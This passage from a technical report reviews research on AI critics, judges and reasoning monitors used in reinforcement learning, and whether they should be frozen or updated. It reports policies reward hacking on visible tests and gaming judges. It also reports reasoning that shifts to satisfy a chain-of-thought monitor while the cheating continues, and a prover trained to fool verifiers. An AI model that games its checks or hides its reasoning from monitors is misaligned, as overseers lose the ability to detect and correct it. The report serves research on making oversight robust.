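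Zhou and Tao's own experiment produced both kinds of run. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to write short Python programs, each rewarded for passing one visible test. The main way to cheat was to write a program that passed that test without solving the general problem. Hidden tests, which didn't affect the reward, showed whether a program really worked.

A policy using this cheat can settle on its answer very early, so their monitor cut the reasoning short, had the policy answer from that point, and measured how often this early answer matched the final one. An attempt lost reward if this rate was above the average for its group of eight. One version cut the reasoning at five points and the other at one. The table shows the results after 120 training steps.

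| Monitor in the reward | Median monitor score | Passed the visible test but failed a hidden one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 98% |
| Five cuts, first run | 0 | 16% |
| Five cuts, second run | 0 | 94% |
| Five cuts, third run | 0 | 88% |
| One cut, first run | 0 | 93% |
| One cut, second run | 0 | 13% |
| One cut, third run | 0 | 9% |

The median monitor score was zero in all six monitored runs, although three of them failed hidden tests about as often as the run without a monitor. Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random seed. With the one-cut monitor, the average score was lowest in the run with the most failures (0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two). In the runs with many failures, the reasoning had changed enough to satisfy the monitor, but most of the programs still failed.

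The low-failure runs don't prove that the monitor worked, either. Every run started with a mixture of honest and cheating programs, and one didn't start failing almost constantly until step 96. The others might have done the same if training had continued. The last column also includes some failures that weren't the simple cheat. In the 88% run, Zhou and Tao couldn't classify 86 of the 113 programs that failed this way.

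A third monitor checked the policy's internal activity for signs of cheating. Its scores were close to zero from the first recorded step, yet all three policies trained with it ended up failing hidden tests at least 95% of the time. The monitor had passed an earlier accuracy check, but during training it read that activity at a different point in the text, where it no longer worked. A developer watching only the score would have thought the policy was well behaved.

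These monitors measured when the policy settled on an answer, not whether it gave good reasons. Zhou and Tao also tested a judge that read the reasoning and the code, but it detected cheating no better than chance, so they didn't use it in training. So their results are indirect evidence about critics that assess arguments, but they show that passing a monitor of the reasoning can't replace a check on the behavior.

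### Reasoning graded by accident

Developers have also accidentally let critics read the reasoning of commercial models during training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a case at OpenAI, where some of the models that supplied rewards could see the policy's chain of thought. This affected 1.5% of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Anthropic made a similar mistake in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for three of its models, including Opus 4.6.

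OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the rewards, and that a standard score for how much the reasoning reveals stayed about constant. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and considered about 80% of its initial concern answered. It roughly estimated a 3% chance that the training had taught the models not to mention misaligned goals or other worrying things.

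The review's remaining doubt is about rare events. If a policy mentioned such a goal in 0.1% of the affected attempts and lost reward each time, that would be 15 attempts in a million overall (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). The average reward and a general score for the reasoning would hardly change. But commercial training runs are so large that even this slight pressure might be enough to remove the remarks. OpenAI saw no substantial change in experiments that applied more of this pressure than its released models had received, though Redwood Research points out that rare remarks about goals may respond differently from the properties OpenAI tested.

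### Rewarding reasons for being accurate

A developer can instead reward reasoning for revealing what influenced the answer, whether the influence was good or bad. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. A second model read the reasoning and predicted what the first model would have answered without the hint. Training favored reasoning that made this prediction correct, which meant reasoning that mentioned the hint's influence when the hint had changed the answer and didn't claim an influence when it hadn't.

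This raised the monitor's accuracy by 35 points. The gain didn't carry over to hints that argued against an answer, and it was only about 2 points for more general changes to the questions. Hase and Potts deliberately did not try to change the behavior, so a trained model might defer to the professor as often as before.

Yan and Hewitt got a similar result with a different method. They had a model work out from past attempts what the reward really favored, then trained their policies to state this in their reasoning. The monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, while the violation rate fell only from 87% to 79%. Some of the reasoning became blunt, with statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution". On the comparison task, the method also caused false alarms about models trained on the correct reward.

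In both studies the reasons improved while the behavior stayed much the same, but here the better reasons make the behavior easier to catch. This helps only if someone acts on what the reasoning reveals. If a developer responds by penalizing every admission in the next round of training, the incentive to leave things out returns.

### Changing a fact that the reason depends on

A developer can directly test whether a stated reason influenced an action by changing the fact that the reason depends on. Suppose the policy's justification for calling its path check safe is that only administrators can create directories. The developer can change the task so that anyone can create them. If the policy was relying on that restriction, it should now write a stricter check. If it writes the same check with a different justification, the first reason probably made no difference.

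Howe and Carroll's examples would suit this test well. One model recommended the immediate reward because the user might not need it in a year, and it could be given the same question from a user who certainly will. Howe and Carroll didn't try this, but models with opposite training did justify opposite recommendations on the same kind of question, which suggests that the conclusion was shaping the reasons.

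Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, ran a test of this kind on models that predict the outcome of Chinese criminal cases. The models reason in four steps, from the facts to the law, the charge and the sentence. In the first stage of training, a model imitated reasoning written by a larger one. In the second, reinforcement learning rewarded correct predictions, with a quarter of the weight on whether all four steps were present and consistent with each other. A model could presumably earn part of that quarter by filling in the steps after choosing a verdict.

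Kang and colleagues' legal collaborators took 500 test cases and changed one decisive fact in each, such as the severity of an injury or the quantity of drugs. They then counted how often the model changed the law it cited, the charge or the sentence in the direction the law required.

| Model | Decision changed as it should |
|---|---|
| Before either stage of training | 0.43 |
| After imitating written reasoning | 0.61 |
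| After reinforcement learning as well | 0.83 |

The fully trained model still failed to respond in about one case in six. Its score also depended heavily on the reasoning it had imitated, which was written by a larger model that had the real verdict in each case. When the larger model's instructions let it start from the verdict and explain backward, the fully trained model scored only 0.60 on the changed cases. Its score for predicting sentences fell much less, from 0.551 to 0.522, so a developer who checked only the predictions could easily have missed the difference.

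The 0.83 shows that the prediction depends on the changed fact. Kang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that the written reasoning drives the prediction. But a model could respond directly to a more serious injury and then write four steps to match. To rule this out, a researcher would have to keep the case the same, change the written reasoning, and check whether the predicted sentence changed. A low score is also ambiguous, because the untrained model may not have known enough law to see why the changed fact mattered.

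The test also needs a control with irrelevant changes. A model that altered its sentence whenever anything in the case changed would do fairly well when the decisive facts changed, but it would also alter the sentence when only the defendant's name did. For the file function, the developer could rename the server. A good reason should still apply after the renaming, but no longer apply if administrators lose their exclusive control.

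### Judges that rationalize their verdicts

Judges also give reasons for their verdicts. A policy may revise its work to address those reasons, and a developer may read them to check whether the judge is still doing its job. Neither will work if the stated reasons aren't the ones that produced the verdict.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested this by changing things that shouldn't affect a model's choice. Five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most of the experiments, the same language model wrote both summaries, which were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers changed only the labels, which were missing, correct, swapped or replaced with an impressive but meaningless badge.

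Some judges adjusted their explanations to the labels without changing their verdicts. About 43% of Mistral's explanations leaned toward what the label suggested, as did 25–35% of Llama's. For the other three judges, the share was 10% or less.

Tapwal and colleagues also report that explanations changed greatly whenever the labels did, even when the verdict stayed the same. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means opposite, the average differences were between 0.75 and 0.81. Unrelated texts should score about 0.5, and two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries are unlikely to be further apart than that, so the size of this effect is doubtful.

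In another test, the judges chose between summaries with swapped labels and then learned the correct labels. They reversed or otherwise changed their verdicts 76–85% of the time. This result is less bad than it sounds because the summaries were equally good, so a judge that had to pick one had little basis for choosing except the label.

The most effective remedy made the judge write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, before scoring. The judge could not change these notes afterwards and had to base its scores and verdict on them. With this method, only 5–22% of verdicts changed after the correct labels appeared. Part of the improvement probably came from ties. Without labels, judges using this method called 82–94% of the equal pairs a tie, while judges that answered directly almost never did.

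Asking judges for more reasoning without fixing the evidence in advance made them favour padded summaries more. Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary in each pair. Judges that answered directly shifted toward the padded summary by 4 to 11 percentage points, while judges told to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing shifted by 9 to 14 points. Judges whose notes were fixed in advance shifted by at most 2 points.

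Tapwal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only comparisons of summaries, gave no margins of error, and didn't have people check the scores for the explanations. They also treat ignoring labels as necessary for a trustworthy explanation but not sufficient. A judge could ignore every label and still give reasons that had nothing to do with its verdict.

Training can make this kind of bias much stronger. The models that Yan and Hewitt rewarded for favoring Gemini gave biased scores in 93–100% of comparisons. Their reasoning rarely mentioned which company's model had written which answer, so reading it more carefully would not have helped. Swapping the names on the two answers would have been a better test, because a fair judge should give each answer the same score under either name.

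## Whether critics should be frozen or updated during training

In earlier sections, most of the judges that policies learned to exploit had frozen weights. A frozen judge can't drift, but the policy can exploit the same mistake for the whole run. If the judge never detects that the file function also opens files in "/safedir_old", training can reward that flaw thousands of times. A frozen critic's advice can also go out of date, because the policy stops making the mistakes the critic is good at finding.

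Retraining the critic during the run could fix both problems, but only if there is evidence of which verdicts were wrong. In the invented example from the second section, the judge starts by accepting 54 sound programs and 8 flawed ones, so 13% of the work it accepts is flawed. After the policy learns to write more persuasive flaws, the judge accepts 22 flawed programs instead of 8, and the share rises to 29%. If a developer then retrained the judge on the programs it had accepted, labeled as good work, the judge would learn to treat those flaws as acceptable.

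### Three kinds of independence

A critic can be independent of the policy in its weights, its errors and its labels. Its weights are independent if training the policy doesn't change them. Its errors are independent if it is usually right about the work that the policy gets wrong. Its labels are independent if the information used to correct it comes from neither model's judgment, as in *RLAC*, where an outside check confirms each fault.

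A critic can have one kind of independence without the others. Zhou's judge was the same model as the policy, but it shared few of the policy's errors once it had to commit to its own answer first. The opposite can also happen. In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on math problems with diagrams but no answer key, using a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge. The policy answered each question eight times, and each answer's reward was the share of attempts that agreed with it, adjusted slightly by the judge's score.

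Accuracy on MathVision, a set of visual math problems, rose from 25.0% to 30.9% in the best run. But the judge started with the same misconceptions as the policy. Wu and colleagues describe an "incorrect consensus", in which most of the policy's attempts give the same wrong answer, the judge rates it highly, and training reinforces it.

Even a judge that disagreed with a popular wrong answer could have done little to lower its reward. With the paper's settings, the highest judge score raises a reward only about 10% above what the lowest would give, so a wrong answer that four of the eight attempts share always earns more than a right answer that three share. Wu and colleagues leave open how such a system could improve beyond the judge's ability and when a developer should update the judge.

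### A judge that trains alongside the policy

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, compared a frozen judge with an updated one. Their judge was a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model that scored solutions to math problems. Its input included the correct answer, so it only had to check whether the policy's solution reached the same result. Before policy training began, the judge correctly classified 89.4% of the solutions in VerifyBench, a fixed test set.

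A program called Math-Verify makes the same decision using fixed rules. On VerifyBench it accepted only 15 of 549 wrong solutions, but it also rejected 204 of 549 right ones, often because their answers were in a format it didn't expect. A solution that Math-Verify accepts is therefore almost certainly right. Hong and colleagues used this to correct the reward model at every training step:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to a problem, and the reward model's scores determine how the policy changes.
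2. Math-Verify finds the solutions it accepts as right, and the method picks one at random.
3. An assistant model rewrites that solution so that it ends in a wrong answer, and Math-Verify confirms that the answer is wrong.
4. The reward model trains on the pair, learning to score the right solution above the wrong one.

The last step minimizes

−log σ(s₊ − s₋),

where s₊ and s₋ are the scores of the right and wrong solutions, and σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as the right solution pulls ahead.

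With the frozen reward model, the policy's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its average reward jumped to nearly 1. Its final accuracy was 29.7%, far below the 54.6% it scored before training. With the updated reward model, the policy finished at 58.1%, and its average reward stayed around 0.5. A small Llama policy showed the same contrast. The frozen reward model failed even though its input included the right answer, so an answer key doesn't protect a judge that can be swayed by other features of a solution.

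Updating may have worked because of how Hong and colleagues built the pairs. Both solutions in a pair have the policy's current style and differ mainly in whether they are right, so the reward model can't tell them apart by style. But each pair needs a solution that Math-Verify accepts. If the policy had already switched entirely to fooling the judge on some problem, there would be no such solution, and the reward model would learn nothing from that problem.

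Math-Verify, the check used to correct the reward model, also did well as the reward by itself. Across five benchmarks, the policy averaged 57.5% with Math-Verify and 58.0% with the updated reward model, a difference that may be noise. Updating the reward model this way would help more where a check rarely accepts bad work but rejects too much good work to serve as the reward.

### Advice that goes out of date

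A critic that gives advice can become less useful even if nobody exploits it. *No More Stale Feedback* collected a policy's failures from early, middle and late in training and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe the cause of each one. The most common causes changed over time, more clearly in online shopping and web search than in household and science tasks, where some kinds of failure persisted.

Their method, ECHO, trains the critic and the policy together. The policy attempts a task, and the task's own scoring system gives the attempt a score s between 0 and 1. The critic reads the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The policy then makes a new attempt with each critique, and the new score, s′, is the policy's reward. The critic's reward is

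ln[(1 − s + 0.1) / (1 − s′ + 0.1)].

This formula gives a larger reward for improvements near the top of the scale. A critique that raises the score from 0.90 to 0.95 receives 0.29, while one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.15 receives 0.05. Without this weighting, the critic would have less incentive to find the small flaws that remain in nearly perfect work.

The researchers also ran ECHO with a frozen critic. The table gives the scores for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy.

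| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Updated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Web search | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

The policy did worse with the frozen critic than with no critic on two of the four tasks. A larger policy also did worse with the frozen critic on the science experiments, but not on the household tasks.

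The frozen critic in these results may have given poor advice from the beginning rather than gone out of date, because it was apparently the starting model, with no training as a critic. The same doubt applies to the frozen critics that didn't help in debate training. The shopping runs are better evidence that a frozen critic goes out of date, because theirs looked useful at first and fell behind later. A cleaner test would train a critic for half the run and then freeze it.

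The updated critic's advice became more specific as the policy improved. On the shopping task, the share of critiques that gave only general guidance fell from 62% to 9%, while the share that identified a precise error rose from 13% to 42%. The policy also fixed the problem named in the critique in 95% of cases late in training, up from 75% early on. Gemini made these classifications.

The critic and the policy learn from the same scores, and the critic is instructed not to question them. If an attempt gets full marks, the critic must answer "none". This is probably harmless in these simulated tasks, where the scoring is likely to be accurate enough. But if an AI judge did the scoring and gave full marks to a flawed attempt, the critic would still have to answer "none".

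### Looking for the judge's mistakes first

A developer can also search for the judge's mistakes before the policy finds them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained three kinds of models to do this. A small verifier learned to predict whether solutions were correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write incorrect ones that would fool it. The researchers repeated this for several rounds, so each new verifier trained against stronger provers.

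If the task were to write the file function, the sneaky prover would earn its reward by writing a path check that looked right but also allowed "/safedir_old". The developer knows that the sneaky prover's solutions are wrong, so one that fools the verifier becomes a labeled training example for the next verifier.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions but worse at checking the sneaky prover's. So a solution that a later verifier would reject could still fool a person, and a developer would need to keep the sneaky prover out of use.

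Shao and colleagues also retrained their proof verifier between rounds, but not against a model trained to deceive it.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that searches for errors in a reward model trained on human preferences. The training data consists of pairs of responses, one of which people preferred. REFORM uses one language model to write good responses and another, trained on reversed preferences, to write bad ones. As each model writes, REFORM steers it toward wording that the reward model scores wrongly, which should produce good responses with low scores and bad responses with high scores.

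Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model ranked most confidently. They then trained a new reward model on the original data plus the errors they found, with corrected labels. The new model was usually less affected by superficial changes such as padding and misspellings, although it did slightly worse with changes in capitalization.

REFORM's search beat simpler methods at finding good responses that the reward model scored too low, but did only about as well as them at finding bad responses that the model scored too high. The bad responses matter more for this report because a policy could exploit them.

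The corrected labels also depend on the two writing models. If the model trained to write badly happens to produce a good response, REFORM still labels it bad, and the new reward model learns to penalize a good response. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 assess whether the responses were good or bad as intended, and they suggest that people could label the examples instead. REFORM searches only once, before the policy's training starts, so the new reward model is itself frozen during that training. It may avoid the mistakes REFORM found but still make others that only a trained policy would reveal.

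### A frozen judge that held

The best case for freezing a judge comes from *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the earlier experiment with a judge designed to give accurate probabilities. The company FuturixAI ran the experiment on its own judge, which had about 26 billion parameters. The policy had 1.7 billion. The researchers adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers from four other models, then froze the judge.

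Training with this judge raised the policy's accuracy on MATH500 from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key. Random rewards gave 72.8%. The judge's average score stayed 4 to 6 points below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so the policy showed no sign of gradually learning to fool it.

The FuturixAI run lasted only 100 steps, however, and Hong and colleagues' frozen judge also seemed fine at that point. By the time the judge failed, their policy had written at least 60,000 answers, more than twice as many as in the whole FuturixAI run.

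The frozen judge did become less accurate when the problems changed. In a second experiment, the policy trained only on 1,758 problems that it had mostly failed. The judge gave the policy's answers an average probability of 0.28 of being right, but only 17% were. The share of wrong answers the judge accepted stayed at 9–10% throughout, so the policy wasn't exploiting the judge.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of this error. Of the answers used to adjust the judge, 36% were right. Suppose the judge's evidence for an answer is just strong enough to give it a probability of 0.5 in that set. The odds have then risen from 0.36/0.64 to 1, a factor of 1.78. If only 17% of answers are right to begin with, the same evidence gives odds of

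1.78 × 0.17/0.83 = 0.36,

which is a probability of 0.27. On the full set of problems, where the policy was right far more often, the judge's scores were slightly too low, which fits this explanation.

The researchers suggest readjusting the judge with about a hundred labeled answers to hard problems, though they didn't test this. This would be a very limited update because it changes only two numbers, which convert the judge's raw probability into a reward. The judge would still be able to recognize the same flaws as before, but no new ones.

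### A fail rate that fell and rose again

Verdicts from a frozen judge can also vary in ways that look like drift. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Ikezogwo, Seyfioglu and colleagues (2026) trained an image model to show a person wearing a chosen garment, a task called virtual try-on. In one version, the judge was GPT-5-mini, which they did not retrain. It wrote a checklist for each pair of photos and marked each item as passed or failed. The table shows how its fail rate changed.

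| Stage of training | Checklist items failed |
|---|---|
| Steps 1–5 | 11% |
| Steps 6–19 | 14% |
| Around step 40, when reward peaked | 3% |
| Around step 60 | 15% |
| End of the run | 19% |

Ikezogwo and colleagues conclude that the judge gave different verdicts on images of similar quality at different times, but the images had changed too. GPT-5, their separate evaluator, found fewer errors at step 40 than before training, and its count had risen again by step 60. A consistent judge would also have failed fewer items at step 40 and more afterwards.

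The fall to 3% still looks too large for better images alone to explain. GPT-5's weighted error count fell roughly 16%, from about 6.0 to 5.1, while the checklist's fail rate fell by nearly four-fifths. The policy had learned to blur the details of garments, probably because smooth images have fewer visible faults. In one checklist the researchers examined, 19 of the 37 items were general checks that every image passed. These results suggest that the policy exploited the judge, but the error count and the fail rate aren't directly comparable. Running the same judge and checklists on saved images from each stage would show whether the judge's standard had changed.

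Some of the variation is noise. When GPT-5-mini listed errors instead of using a checklist, its counts for eight attempts at the same dress ranged from 0 to 17. It found no errors in an image that was missing the dress's long sleeves.

### Testing updated critics on old mistakes

As the second section explained, a critic that trains alongside the policy may forget old mistakes, and it could then miss them if a developer used it on another model. The labels partly determine whether an update causes this softening, and developers can detect it only by testing the critic on old work.

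| Method | Source of correct labels | Result on old or fixed work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooper | Reference answers, checked by Math-Verify | Accuracy steady at about 89.7% |
| ECHO | The task's own scoring | No test on old failures |
| Prover-verifier games | Whether each solution is correct | Verifier became harder to fool, but this doesn't isolate old mistakes |
| REFORM | Human preferences for the original pairs, and the intended quality of the generated responses | Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another |

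REFORM's drops amount to about 3 and 9 pairs out of 512, so they could be due to chance. REFORM also retrains on all the old data along with the new, which is a simple way to protect against forgetting.

Hong and colleagues' result is the most reassuring, because they tested the reward model on the same set throughout training and its accuracy changed by less than half a point. But a judge can soften without its overall accuracy changing. On a test set with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, a judge that accepts 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones is 90% accurate. If it becomes more lenient and accepts 98% of the right ones and 18% of the wrong ones, it is still 90% accurate, although its false acceptance rate has nearly doubled.

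VerifyBench also didn't contain the solutions that had fooled the frozen reward model. Hong and colleagues had run both versions, so they could have tested the updated one on those solutions. If it had rejected them, that would have been direct evidence that updating had closed the gap, rather than that the policy had just taken a different path.

ECHO needs a test like this even more, because late in training its critic gave general guidance on the shopping task in only 9% of critiques. The policy had needed general guidance early in training. Giving the late critic some of the policy's failures from early in training would show whether the critic could still provide that guidance.

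These tests don't need many examples to catch a large change. With 100 flawed pieces of work and a false acceptance rate of 10%, the margin of error is about 6 points. A rise to 25% would be obvious, but a rise to 13% could easily be chance. A developer could keep a few hundred pieces of work with confirmed flaws from each stage of training and run every new version of the critic on all of them before letting its verdicts affect the policy.
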